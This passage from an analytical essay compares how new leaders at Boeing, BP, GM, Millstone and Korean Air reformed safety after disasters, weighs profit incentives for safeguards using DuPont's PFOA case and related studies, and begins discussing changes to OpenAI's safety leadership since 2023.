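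Much of Ortberg's reform programme was set before he arrived. The FAA had capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month straight after the blowout. The expert panel had suggested giving Boeing six months to write an action plan, but the FAA demanded one in 90 days, and Boeing delivered it in May 2024 under Calhoun. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), published a month after Ortberg arrived. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and the FAA was tracking each one.

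Since then the FAA has given powers back to Boeing in stages. Production rises in steps of about five aircraft a month, roughly six months apart, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing also regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval an aircraft needs before it can carry passengers (FAA, 2026). The FAA had taken that right away for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022.

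| Date | What the FAA allowed |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | No more than 38 MAX jets a month |
| May 2025 | Boeing keeps its delegated certification powers for three more years |
| September 2025 | Boeing issues certificates for some MAX and 787 jets, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | 42 MAX jets a month |
| May 2026 | 47 MAX jets a month |
| July 2026 | Boeing issues certificates for all MAX and 787 jets |

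Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks, while the factories and the workforce stayed the same. This was a good way to test whether Boeing's own people were more lenient. If they had been, the quality findings should have differed between the two sets of weeks, but over eight months they were comparable. However, everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so the test is weaker evidence of what will happen when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing. It also tested Boeing's inspectors, so it can't show how much their chief executive contributed.

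Ortberg told a Senate hearing in April 2025 that Boeing would not raise output unless its production system was stable, according to Fortune (2025), and he has since had to keep to that. In October 2026 he reported that rework in final assembly had improved by 40 per cent since the start of 2025, but that Boeing was taking longer than expected to show it could sustain 47 jets a month. It now expects to stabilise at that rate in 2027 and to reach 52 in the second half of the year. Boeing will also miss its target of 500 deliveries from the 737 programme in 2026, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

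The missed target may be better evidence of a changed culture than the 40 per cent, because this time Boeing let the schedule slip. Ortberg also told investors that Renton could not build 57 jets a month with its current safety and quality processes, which is partly why Boeing opened another line in Everett. But he needs the FAA's approval for each increase, so nobody can tell how far he would have slowed down by choice. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA had added the 737 to Everett's production certificate by late November, but that Boeing still had to finish an audit before it could deliver jets built there.

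Several other things could explain the better factory figures. The production cap gave workers more time for each aircraft, and would have done so under any leader. Boeing raised more than $20 billion from investors in October 2024, which let it survive the slower pace. In 2025 it bought back Spirit AeroSystems, whose fuselages had often arrived with defects. Some improvement was also likely after a year as bad as 2024.

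The regulator's approval is imperfect evidence. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that those processes were not effective. The German news site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the inspector general has since opened another review of how the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers.

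The figures also cover only factory work on airliners, so they are little help in judging Boeing's other products, such as the Starliner capsule. On Starliner, the company said that NASA's criticism would "reinforce" its existing efforts, according to NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026). The figures don't show whether employees now trust Speak Up, either. The NTSB asked the FAA in 2025 to convene a new independent panel on safety culture at Boeing's airliner business. Interviews on the scale of the first panel's would be the best way to find out whether Ortberg has closed the gap between managers and staff.

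### Did Boeing need an engineer?

Before Ortberg's appointment, three management researchers argued in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Boeing Fix Itself?* that Boeing was promoting the wrong kind of person. Calhoun and Stephanie Pope, whom Boeing had just put in charge of its airliner business, were both accounting graduates who had spent much of their careers in finance. Neither had experience of aircraft manufacturing or safety. The researchers argued that training affects what people notice, so an accountant may miss things in a factory that an engineer would see.

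According to INSEAD, Boeing laid off up to 20 per cent of its technical staff during the pandemic. The expert panel later found that the people who certified aircraft for the FAA had become less experienced as older colleagues left or retired. A leader who had worked in a factory might have valued that experience more. But an engineer in charge would have faced the same losses, because airlines had almost stopped buying aircraft in 2020.

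Muilenburg is the obvious counterexample, as the researchers acknowledged. He had an engineering degree and decades of experience at Boeing, but he did not foresee the MAX disasters. Pope also complicates the argument, because she was not an engineer but was running the airliner business when its factories began to improve. Her boss was an engineer by then, so together they may have had the combination of engineering training and long experience at Boeing that neither had alone.

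The researchers concluded that good governance matters more than a good leader. Among other changes, they wanted Boeing to move the role of "accountable executive" for safety from its chief executive to someone else, so that the person in that role would not also have to worry about deliveries. This would help only if that person could overrule the chief executive on safety, because otherwise they would take the blame for failures while the chief executive still controlled the money.

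### BP: an insider between two disasters

BP promoted an insider after one fatal accident, and he was still in charge when the next one happened. In March 2005 workers at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP's managers had taken a drop in ordinary injuries, such as falls, as a sign that the refineries were unlikely to blow up.

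Tony Hayward, a geologist who had joined BP in 1982, became chief executive that May and promised to concentrate on safe and reliable operations. BP introduced a common system for managing its operations, and an independent expert reported to the board on how well the company was carrying out the Baker panel's recommendations. But Hayward was also cutting costs. In October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix.

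The next disaster came on 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. BP's managers and the rig's crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. A presidential commission blamed management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

Hayward had run BP's exploration and production business before he became chief executive, so he knew that part of the company best, but his knowledge did not prevent the blowout. The limited scope of outside oversight may matter more. The Baker panel and the independent expert covered only BP's US refineries, and nobody from outside was checking its drilling as persistently.

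Bob Dudley, who had come to BP through the Amoco merger, replaced Tony Hayward as chief executive after the Deepwater Horizon spill. He created a central safety and operational risk function with its own engineers inside the operating businesses. They reported through a separate line of management and had the authority to intervene in or stop any technical activity. NASA's safety staff had lacked that independence before the Columbia accident. Dudley chose an insider to lead the function, Mark Bly, a BP executive who had led the company's internal investigation of the blowout.

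BP's annual reports show that its most serious leaks and similar events fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. But BP also sold about $38 billion of assets to pay for the spill, and in early 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery itself, so it had fewer pipes and tanks that could leak. It was under outside pressure too. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and had to accept two outside monitors, one for the safety of its drilling and one for ethics. The US government barred it from new federal contracts until 2014. Dudley's new function probably helped, but the leak figures don't show how much of the drop was due to it rather than to the asset sales and outside pressure.

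### General Motors: an insider and a monitor

Mary Barra had been chief executive of General Motors (GM) for a few weeks when the company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in February 2014. The switch could slip out of position if a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. The engine would then cut out, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

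Engineers had known for about a decade that the cars could stall, but had classed this as a customer inconvenience rather than a safety problem. NASA had similarly treated foam damage as a maintenance issue. In 2006, an engineer at the carmaker approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made it much harder for investigators to work out why newer cars were safer.

Barra was a career insider who had started at GM in 1980, at 18, and had been in charge of product development since 2011. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He found a long record of incompetence and neglect but no evidence that Barra had known about the defect. His report described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody intended to carry it out. Critics pointed out that his law firm had long worked for GM.

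Barra dismissed 15 people, some of them executives, and disciplined five more. This suggests an insider can act against colleagues, at least after a damning report and with Congress watching. She also made Jeff Boyer, another GM veteran, head of vehicle safety, hired more investigators and encouraged employees to report hazards. GM issued 84 recalls in 2014, covering about 27 million vehicles in the United States. Much of the increase came from GM finally dealing with old defects, so the high number of recalls is not good evidence that Barra was failing.

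Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had little choice about some of the changes at GM. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $35 million and to meet its officials every month. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case and to accept a federal monitor for three years. The monitor, Bart Schwartz, reviewed how GM handled recalls, how it shared engineering information about possible defects and what it told the public about safety. The Justice Department dropped the charge in 2018.

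GM's later record is mixed. From 2016 it repeatedly asked the regulator to excuse it from recalling trucks with airbag inflators made by Takata, a supplier whose inflators had killed people in other makers' cars. GM argued that its own trucks were safe and paid for a long study to support this. The regulator refused in 2020 and made it recall 5.9 million vehicles. That could have been an honest technical disagreement, but GM's self-driving car company, Cruise, did something worse. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise later admitted giving a federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging. Cruise had its own managers, but Barra chaired its board.

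### Millstone: permission to restart

The clearest case of outsiders forcing a company to act is Millstone, a nuclear station with three reactors in Connecticut. An engineer there, George Galatis, had complained for years about how the station moved spent fuel, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut. Investigators found that the plant had come to differ from its licence in many respects and that managers had punished people who raised concerns.

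The nuclear regulator, the NRC, put Millstone in its lowest category, so no reactor there could restart until the commissioners voted to allow it. It also ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to hire two outside groups. One verified that the plant's equipment and documents met its licence. The other, Little Harbor Consultants, monitored how managers treated employees who raised concerns.

In September 1996, Northeast Utilities hired Bruce Kenyon from a South Carolina utility to run its nuclear business. He was an outsider to the company but had long experience with nuclear plants, and he filled other senior jobs with newcomers, some on loan from other utilities. They knew how a good plant worked and had taken no part in the old quarrels at Millstone.

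John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied the recovery, describe how it could have been ruined in 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised safety concerns. The station's own staff for employee concerns investigated while Little Harbor watched, and Kenyon soon conceded that the dismissals were wrong. The old management might have defended the decision for months. A good leader might also have missed the mistake without people whose job was to look for it.

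One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the oldest never ran again. Before the NRC voted on a restart, inspectors had to be satisfied with both the equipment and the treatment of staff, which was a demanding standard. An idle reactor earns nothing, and the shutdown cost Northeast Utilities more than $1 billion, so the company had a strong commercial reason to do whatever the NRC wanted. Kenyon's status as an outsider, the money and the threat of staying shut all favored reform. Northeast Utilities sold the station in 2001, so its later record belongs to another company.

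### Korean Air: an outsider in charge of flying

Korean Air had one of the worst safety records of any large airline in the 1990s. In August 1997 one of its jumbo jets hit a hill on the approach to Guam, killing 228 people. Two of its cargo flights crashed in 1999, one near Shanghai and one near London. Investigators found repeated weaknesses in training and in how crews worked together. Junior pilots sometimes failed to challenge a captain who was making a mistake.

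In 2000 Korean Air hired David Greenberg, who had run flight operations at Delta, to lead its own. This gave him authority over the part of the company that had failed, though he was not the chief executive and the founding Cho family kept control. Greenberg insisted that pilots become fluent in English, the working language of international air traffic control, and brought in a Boeing subsidiary to train and test them. Malcolm Gladwell made the story famous in his 2008 book *Outliers*, where he argued that English also freed crews from the deference built into Korean. Others have questioned how much Korean manners had to do with the crashes, but better training and testing would have helped either way.

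For once, the accident record itself is strong evidence. Gladwell gives the airline's loss rate between 1988 and 1998 as 4.79 aircraft per million departures, about 17 times that of United Airlines. Suppose that Korean Air made 100,000 flights a year in the following decade. At the old rate:

- expected losses in ten years: 4.79 × 1 million flights ÷ 1 million = 4.79 aircraft;
- chance of losing none: e^(−4.79), or about 0.8 per cent.

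The airline lost none that decade. Even if bad luck had made its old record look three times worse than the true risk, the chance of a decade without a loss would have been only about 20 per cent. NASA's 22 safe shuttle flights proved little because the shuttle flew so rarely, but an airline makes that many flights in a couple of hours.

Flying with Korean Air almost certainly became safer, but it is less clear whether Greenberg was the reason. The airline's founder had resigned as chairman in 1999 after South Korea's president publicly criticised its management. Delta and Air France had stopped selling seats on its flights, which gave the founder's family a commercial reason to change. In 2001 the FAA downgraded South Korea's aviation regulator for several months, which restricted what Korean airlines could do in the United States and pushed the government to tighten its supervision.

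### How the cases compare

| Leader | Origin | Expertise | Who could stop work | Outside compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muilenburg, Boeing | Insider | Aircraft engineering | The FAA, which grounded the MAX | Strong on the MAX's design |
| Calhoun, Boeing | Outsider by career, on the board for ten years | Finance and general management | FAA delegates inside Boeing, under pressure from colleagues | Weak in the factories until January 2024 |
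| Ortberg, Boeing | Industry outsider | Aircraft electronics | The FAA, through its control of output | Strong |
| Hayward, BP | Insider | Geology and oil production | Mostly the managers of each operation | Strong at US refineries, weak offshore |
| Dudley, BP | Arrived by merger | Oil production | A central safety function | Strong, with two monitors from 2012 |
| Barra, GM | Insider | Car engineering | Executives who decided on recalls, and the regulator | Strong until 2018 |
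| Kenyon, Millstone | Industry outsider | Nuclear operations | The NRC, through its vote on restarting | Very strong |
| Greenberg, Korean Air | Industry outsider | Flight operations | Greenberg, within flight operations | Strong, partly from other airlines |

Things improved under the three outsiders in the table, Ortberg, Kenyon and Greenberg, while two insiders did worse: Muilenburg lost his job and Hayward presided over a second disaster. But all three outsiders also had a regulator, a government or a business partner demanding change in the work they had come to repair. The table includes no industry outsider who worked without that pressure. Barra comes closest to showing what an insider achieves with it, and her record is better than Hayward's but not clean.

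The focus of outside pressure seems to have mattered as much as its strength, because monitors who look only for a repeat of the last accident will probably miss a different kind. After the MAX crashes, the FAA scrutinised the flight software, but the next accident was caused by a problem on the factory floor. After Texas City, outsiders watched BP's refineries, but the next disaster was on a drilling rig. Millstone's monitors had a wider remit, which covered both the plant and how managers treated people.

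The effect of expertise is harder to judge because almost everyone in the table had some. Calhoun had the least experience of the work that failed, and the door-plug accident happened while he was CEO, but Muilenburg and Hayward were experts and did no better. All three industry outsiders knew the hazardous work in detail. No company here hired a safety reformer from a different field, so these cases provide no direct evidence about such reformers.

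In most of these cases, the power that actually stopped work came from outside the company. The main exception is Dudley's central safety function at BP, which the company created only after 26 people had died in two accidents. Boeing's FAA delegates had the formal authority to refuse an aircraft, but a colleague with a delivery date to meet still pressured one of them.

These five companies are included because they are famous for disasters or dramatic recoveries. A bestseller would not have featured an airline that hired a foreign operations chief and stayed mediocre, and people rarely write about an insider who quietly fixes a refinery. Three successes among three industry outsiders therefore don't establish a success rate.

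## Can any leader reform safety when profit pulls the other way?

At Millstone, Boeing and Korean Air, unsafe work had already become expensive by the time the new leader arrived, so safety reform and financial interests largely aligned. Many companies face no such pressure. If accidents would mostly hurt other people, a company may save money by leaving a hazard alone, and a leader who wants to fix it has to argue against the company's financial interests.

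### A rule for deciding on a safeguard

Suppose that a leader cares only about profit. They will add a safeguard if:

(fall in the probability of an accident) × (loss if it happens) × (share of the loss the firm bears) > cost of the safeguard, including delay

This simplifies a standard idea. *CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2022) notes that theorists treat a chief executive's safety decision as a trade-off between spending to prevent injuries and the expected losses from them.

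In an invented example, a safeguard would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. It would therefore be worth 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, to everyone affected. It would cost $400 million, including profit lost to delay.

| Believed fall in probability | Share of loss the firm bears | Value to the firm | Decision at a cost of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (correct) | All | $1 billion | Add it |
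| 2 points (correct) | A fifth | $200 million | Refuse |
| Half a point (mistaken) | All | $250 million | Refuse |
| Half a point (mistaken) | A fifth | $50 million | Refuse |

An insider who has watched the hazard do no harm for years could easily underestimate the risk, as in the last two rows. If the firm bears the whole loss, a new leader with a better estimate changes the decision. If it bears a fifth, the better estimate raises the safeguard's value to the firm from $50 million to $200 million, still only half its cost. A correct estimate is enough only if the firm bears at least 40 per cent of the loss, and a new leader cannot change the firm's share alone.

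A company could realistically bear as little as a fifth of the losses from a very large disaster. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a company worth $10 billion cannot bear much more than a fifth of a $50 billion loss, even if a court holds it responsible for all of it.

A leader can also lower the cost. Someone who knows the plant well might find a way to get the same protection for $150 million, and the firm would then gain from it even if it bore only a fifth of the loss. This is an advantage of expertise, and sometimes of being an insider.

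The accident record rarely shows whether a safeguard cuts risk by two points or half a point, so people who would rather not spend $400 million on it can usually find a defensible reason to believe the lower figure.

### DuPont in 1984

Lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont made public thousands of internal documents that show a decision of this kind in unusual detail. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting about PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The company knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in local tap water.

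Nine heads of DuPont business units met the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn off the waste, or carry on as before. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on as before, and DuPont more than doubled production.

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total in 1984 money. It would clearly have been worth the cost to society, since Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest.

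DuPont's own sums came out differently because of delay. It eventually agreed to pay over $1 billion, but most of that came in 2005 and 2017. A company discounts distant payments because it can invest the money in the meantime. At the 9.8 per cent interest rate the researchers used, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, and the whole bill came to about $100 million. The calculation then runs:

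- share of the harm DuPont would bear if certain to be caught: $100 million ÷ $369 million, or about 27 per cent;
- chance of being caught at which the incinerator pays for itself: $18.8 million ÷ $100 million, or about 19 per cent.

If the chance of being caught were below 19 per cent, a manager who cared only about shareholders would refuse the incinerator, even knowing exactly what the fines would be. Shapira and Zingales think the perceived chance was lower than that, because DuPont paid so much only after several unlikely things happened. For example, the farmers who first sued found a specialist lawyer through a family connection, and a West Virginia court had just recognised a new kind of claim. Four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6 per cent of the time. But this calculation covers only one way of being caught, and there may have been others, so the argument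 is weaker than it looks. The researchers also concede that they can't tell what odds the executives had in mind.

Mistaken belief may also have played some part. The memo summarising the meeting left out important details and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. An outsider who questioned the medical staff might have rejected that consensus, though the medical director, an insider, had already tried to warn the business heads. But a leader who accepted the true danger and still cared only about profit would have had no reason to reform unless they thought DuPont had at least a one in five chance of being caught.

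DuPont treated its own workers much more carefully than its neighbours. After two of seven babies born to exposed employees had defects of the eyes or nostrils, it moved women out of the PFOA unit. It also set strict exposure limits for staff, but the 1984 memo did not cover limits for the neighbours. The same managers knew about the risk to both groups, and they protected the people whose injuries the company would soon notice and probably have to pay for.

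### Changing who pays without changing the leader

If the share of the loss matters as much as the rule implies, companies should behave differently when the law changes that share, even under the same managers. A US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that those subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 per cent compared with others. The subsidiaries were apparently spending less on pollution controls, and production did not seem to explain the rise.

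The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions. Companies may pollute more when a subsidiary shields them, but they may also put their dirtiest work into subsidiaries to begin with.

The law can give executives a stronger reason to improve safety. In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that executives who don't sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors do, which made it easier to sue them personally. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 per cent over the next two years.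 The effect was larger where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, as one would expect if the ruling caused the fall. It was smaller at companies short of money, so even managers with a strong reason to improve safety may not be able to afford to.

Pay can also give a leader a larger personal stake. Chief executives often hold inside debt, meaning pensions and deferred pay that the company owes them and may never pay if it fails. Wu and colleagues found fewer injuries and illnesses at companies whose chief executives held more of it. The link was stronger where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its workers' injury claims, and there was some evidence that these executives spent more on safety. Cautious people may choose jobs with safe pensions, or boards that value caution may offer them, so the pay itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, a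 reformer is more likely to think about accidents ten years away if some of their pay will still be at risk then.

### Nuclear plants that started chasing profits

The best-known evidence that profit can support safety comes from US nuclear power. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power producers. The utilities could generally charge customers enough to cover their costs, but the independent producers sold electricity at the market price, so they lost a lot of money whenever a reactor was idle. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

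*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). Their workers also received less radiation. The sold reactors were also generating more electricity, so they hadn't become safer by running less. Hausman suggests that owners improved maintenance because the faults that endanger people also shut reactors down.

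But safety incidents at reactors are rare, and the estimates were imprecise. An earlier draft by Hausman (2011) concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases increased. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the initiating events and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. This made the effect much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

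Lei and Tsai's result weakens the claim that profit made reactors safer. Half of the sales had happened by 2001, and the new owners had a reason from the first day to avoid shutdowns, so it is hard for that incentive alone to explain an effect that depends on two years near the end of the decade. But their correction doesn't show that the new owners made reactors more dangerous, which was the original fear. The evidence shows at most that profit-seeking owners did no obvious harm to everyday safety and may have improved it.

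The sales also put new managers in charge of many of the plants, as some supporters had hoped. Any improvement could therefore have come from better managers, the cost of an idle reactor, or both, and comparing sold reactors with unsold ones can't separate the two effects.

Hausman also warns against concluding that the market can replace the regulator. Her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, as the NRC did with Millstone. Without that threat, an owner might keep running a faulty reactor because it still earns money. Owners also have too little private incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because their liability for one is limited. An owner about to close a plant permanently has little future income to protect, so it may skip repairs. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study assumes that this risk rises and falls with smaller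 incidents.

A little separate evidence supports the value of strict regulators. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors that waited longer for their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have caught more problems, but these reactors could also have differed in ways the analysis didn't account for.

### Private-equity owners

Private-equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a relative fall in injuries after such buyouts, even though these owners might seem likely to cut safety budgets. The study covered buyouts of US companies listed on the stock market between 1997 and 2007, and compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. In the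 four years after a buyout, annual injuries per employee were 11 to 15 per cent lower than before it, relative to the comparison group. For an average workplace of 448 people, that meant about three or four fewer injuries a year.

Cohn and colleagues looked at surprise visits by government inspectors, who don't rely on the company's own injury count, because new owners might have discouraged people from reporting injuries. The chance that an inspector would find a serious violation fell by 22 to 29 per cent. The improvement in injuries began only in the second year, which makes sense if new working methods took time to set up.

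After buyouts, injuries fell less, if anything, where the new owners replaced the chief executive. This suggests that a new chief executive was not the main cause of the improvement. It doesn't show that replacing a leader is harmful, because owners may replace leaders at the companies in the worst condition. Executives who went through buyouts talked instead about concentrating on core operations and collecting far more data on daily work. One said that owners sometimes planned for lower profits in the first two years, which he thought listed companies couldn't do.

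The researchers are careful about causation because private-equity firms do not choose companies at random. They found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample was small. Injuries seemed to fall less where a buyout added more debt. Shen and colleagues cite other research finding that private companies have worse safety than listed ones, so private ownership itself probably doesn't help.

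Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11 per cent, after accounting for differences in the patients that homes attract. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, suggests that profit and care might diverge because the government pays much of the bill and the market works badly. A home that cuts its nurses saves money at once, but families may never learn that better staffing would have saved a resident's life, because residents are frail and often die of other causes.

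### When profit supports safety

An injured warehouse worker costs the employer money within weeks, through lost time and higher insurance premiums, but a death in a nursing home or a case of cancer downstream of a factory may cost the company nothing for decades. The table shows how these differences affect the decision rule.

| | Profit tends to support safety | Profit tends to work against safety |
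|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harm | Often enough for managers to see a trend | Perhaps once in several decades |
| People harmed | Employees or customers who can complain or leave | Outsiders who may not know the cause |
| Time until the firm pays | Months | Longer than most leaders stay |
| Effect of a fault on output | Work stops | Work continues until the disaster |
| Regulator | Can find the fault and close the plant | Relies on what the firm reports |
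| Firm's finances | Money to spend and a long future to protect | Short of cash or close to closing |

A regulator's sources of information matter as much as its powers, because a regulator that depends on a company's figures can't do much to make pollution expensive. The US law on toxic chemicals presumed that chemicals already in use in 1976, including PFOA, were safe, and it relied on companies to report substantial risks. When regulators offered a limited amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, according to Shapira and Zingales. DuPont at one point replaced its community safety guideline of one part per billion for PFOA with one 150 times higher.

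A company can reduce ordinary injuries and still fail to prevent a disaster. At BP's Texas City refinery, ordinary injuries fell before the explosion. Cohn and colleagues cite investigators' finding that managers under pressure to cut costs had dropped the replacement of a valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, and that the valve's failure contributed to the explosion. The buyout and deferred-pay studies are weak evidence about rare disasters because they measure the kind of harm that companies already have most reason to prevent.

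Delay can be the largest part of a safeguard's cost. A company with no close rivals loses months of income if it stops to fix a problem, but a company racing against rivals may lose the market. This is why competition matters so much for AI developers.

### Leaders who act on conscience or reputation

Real leaders care about more than profit, and some will protect people even when the company gains nothing. A leader with a conscience counts everyone's losses, including those the firm doesn't bear, and so would add the $400 million safeguard in the example even though the firm gets back only $200 million. The study of chief executives who grew up amid natural disasters suggests that such differences between leaders matter.

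The objection is strongest where safety is cheap. Shapira and Zingales estimate that DuPont stood to earn around $1.1 billion from PFOA, in 1984 money. The incinerator would have cost about 2 per cent of that. Shareholders would hardly have noticed the expense, and no board would have dismissed a chief executive over it. The rule explains why the business heads had no financial reason to build the incinerator, but nothing forced them to refuse it. A different person in charge at DuPont could have prevented a great deal of illness.

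A leader's ability to reform safety is much weaker when safety is expensive. A leader may once give up $200 million of shareholders' money for other people's benefit, but investors can object, and the board can appoint someone who gives more weight to profit. Directors who want a conscientious reformer therefore have to tell investors in advance that profits may fall.

Paul O'Neill, who came from a paper company, made workers' safety his priority as chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa. Alcoa is often cited as proof that a determined leader can put safety first. Cohn and colleagues describe how it tied managers' pay to their safety records and, after a forklift killed an employee, limited forklifts to four miles an hour in its production areas. But its managers also expected safer methods to be more productive. O'Neill may well have been sincere, but he was working on injuries to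 employees, where the right thing to do is mostly also profitable.

Reputation is a less reliable motive than conscience because it depends on other people finding out in time. Boeing's chief executives lost their jobs soon after very public accidents. At DuPont, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 were dead or retired by the time the press took a serious interest in PFOA in 2003. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage and found that the business executives behind DuPont's decision on PFOA escaped blame. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s while it was still using PFOA, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability.

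A leader who wants a reform to survive their departure can make it harder for their successors to neglect safety. They can publish measurements of the hazard, invite an independent monitor who reports to the regulator, and support stricter rules for the whole industry, which would also stop careless rivals from undercutting the company. DuPont's managers did roughly the reverse. They lobbied over the chemicals law while Congress was writing it, and an in-house lawyer later ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a written record about PFOA.

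## How have AI developers changed their safety leadership after failures?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its safety managers several times since 2023, mostly before its worst known accident in July 2026. Insiders led the repair after that accident. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, also kept its founders in charge after its own incidents. The record therefore has almost no examples of outsiders with real power, apart from one who ran OpenAI for three days.

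### The outsider who ran OpenAI for three days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, because it thought he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, filled in for two days. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear was a cross-industry outsider because he knew technology companies but came from a different kind of business.

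Shear (2023) published a plan for his first 30 days. He would hire an independent investigator to examine the dismissal, talk to as many employees, investors and customers as possible, and rebuild the management team. Like Matthew Cooley at the car plant, he meant to ask questions before changing much.

Shear was replaced as OpenAI's interim chief executive before he could carry out his plans. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had offered Altman a job. Investors also wanted him back. The board agreed to reinstate him the next day, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat. Shear had been in charge for around 72 hours, Fortune (2023) reported, and said he was pleased with the result.

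Shear had a chief executive's full formal authority, but he could do little with it once nearly everyone who could build the models was ready to leave together. Boeing's mechanics would have had to leave the factory behind, but an AI developer's staff can take much of what matters with them to another employer within days. A reformer at an AI developer therefore needs the staff's consent more than most chief executives do.

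It is less clear that the episode had much to do with safety. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

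Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a different emphasis in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly over safety without disagreeing over any particular safety decision. On Toner's account, the alleged failure was one of integrity, and there had been no accident to repair. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how an outsider would reform safety, and much better evidence that a board can appoint an outsider and still be unable to keep them.

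### Short stays in the safety posts

In May 2024, OpenAI's new board formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). He left it that September. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair (Fortune, 2024). The committee also gained the power to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). This gave an outsider with technical expertise real authority to stop the company, at least from launching products.

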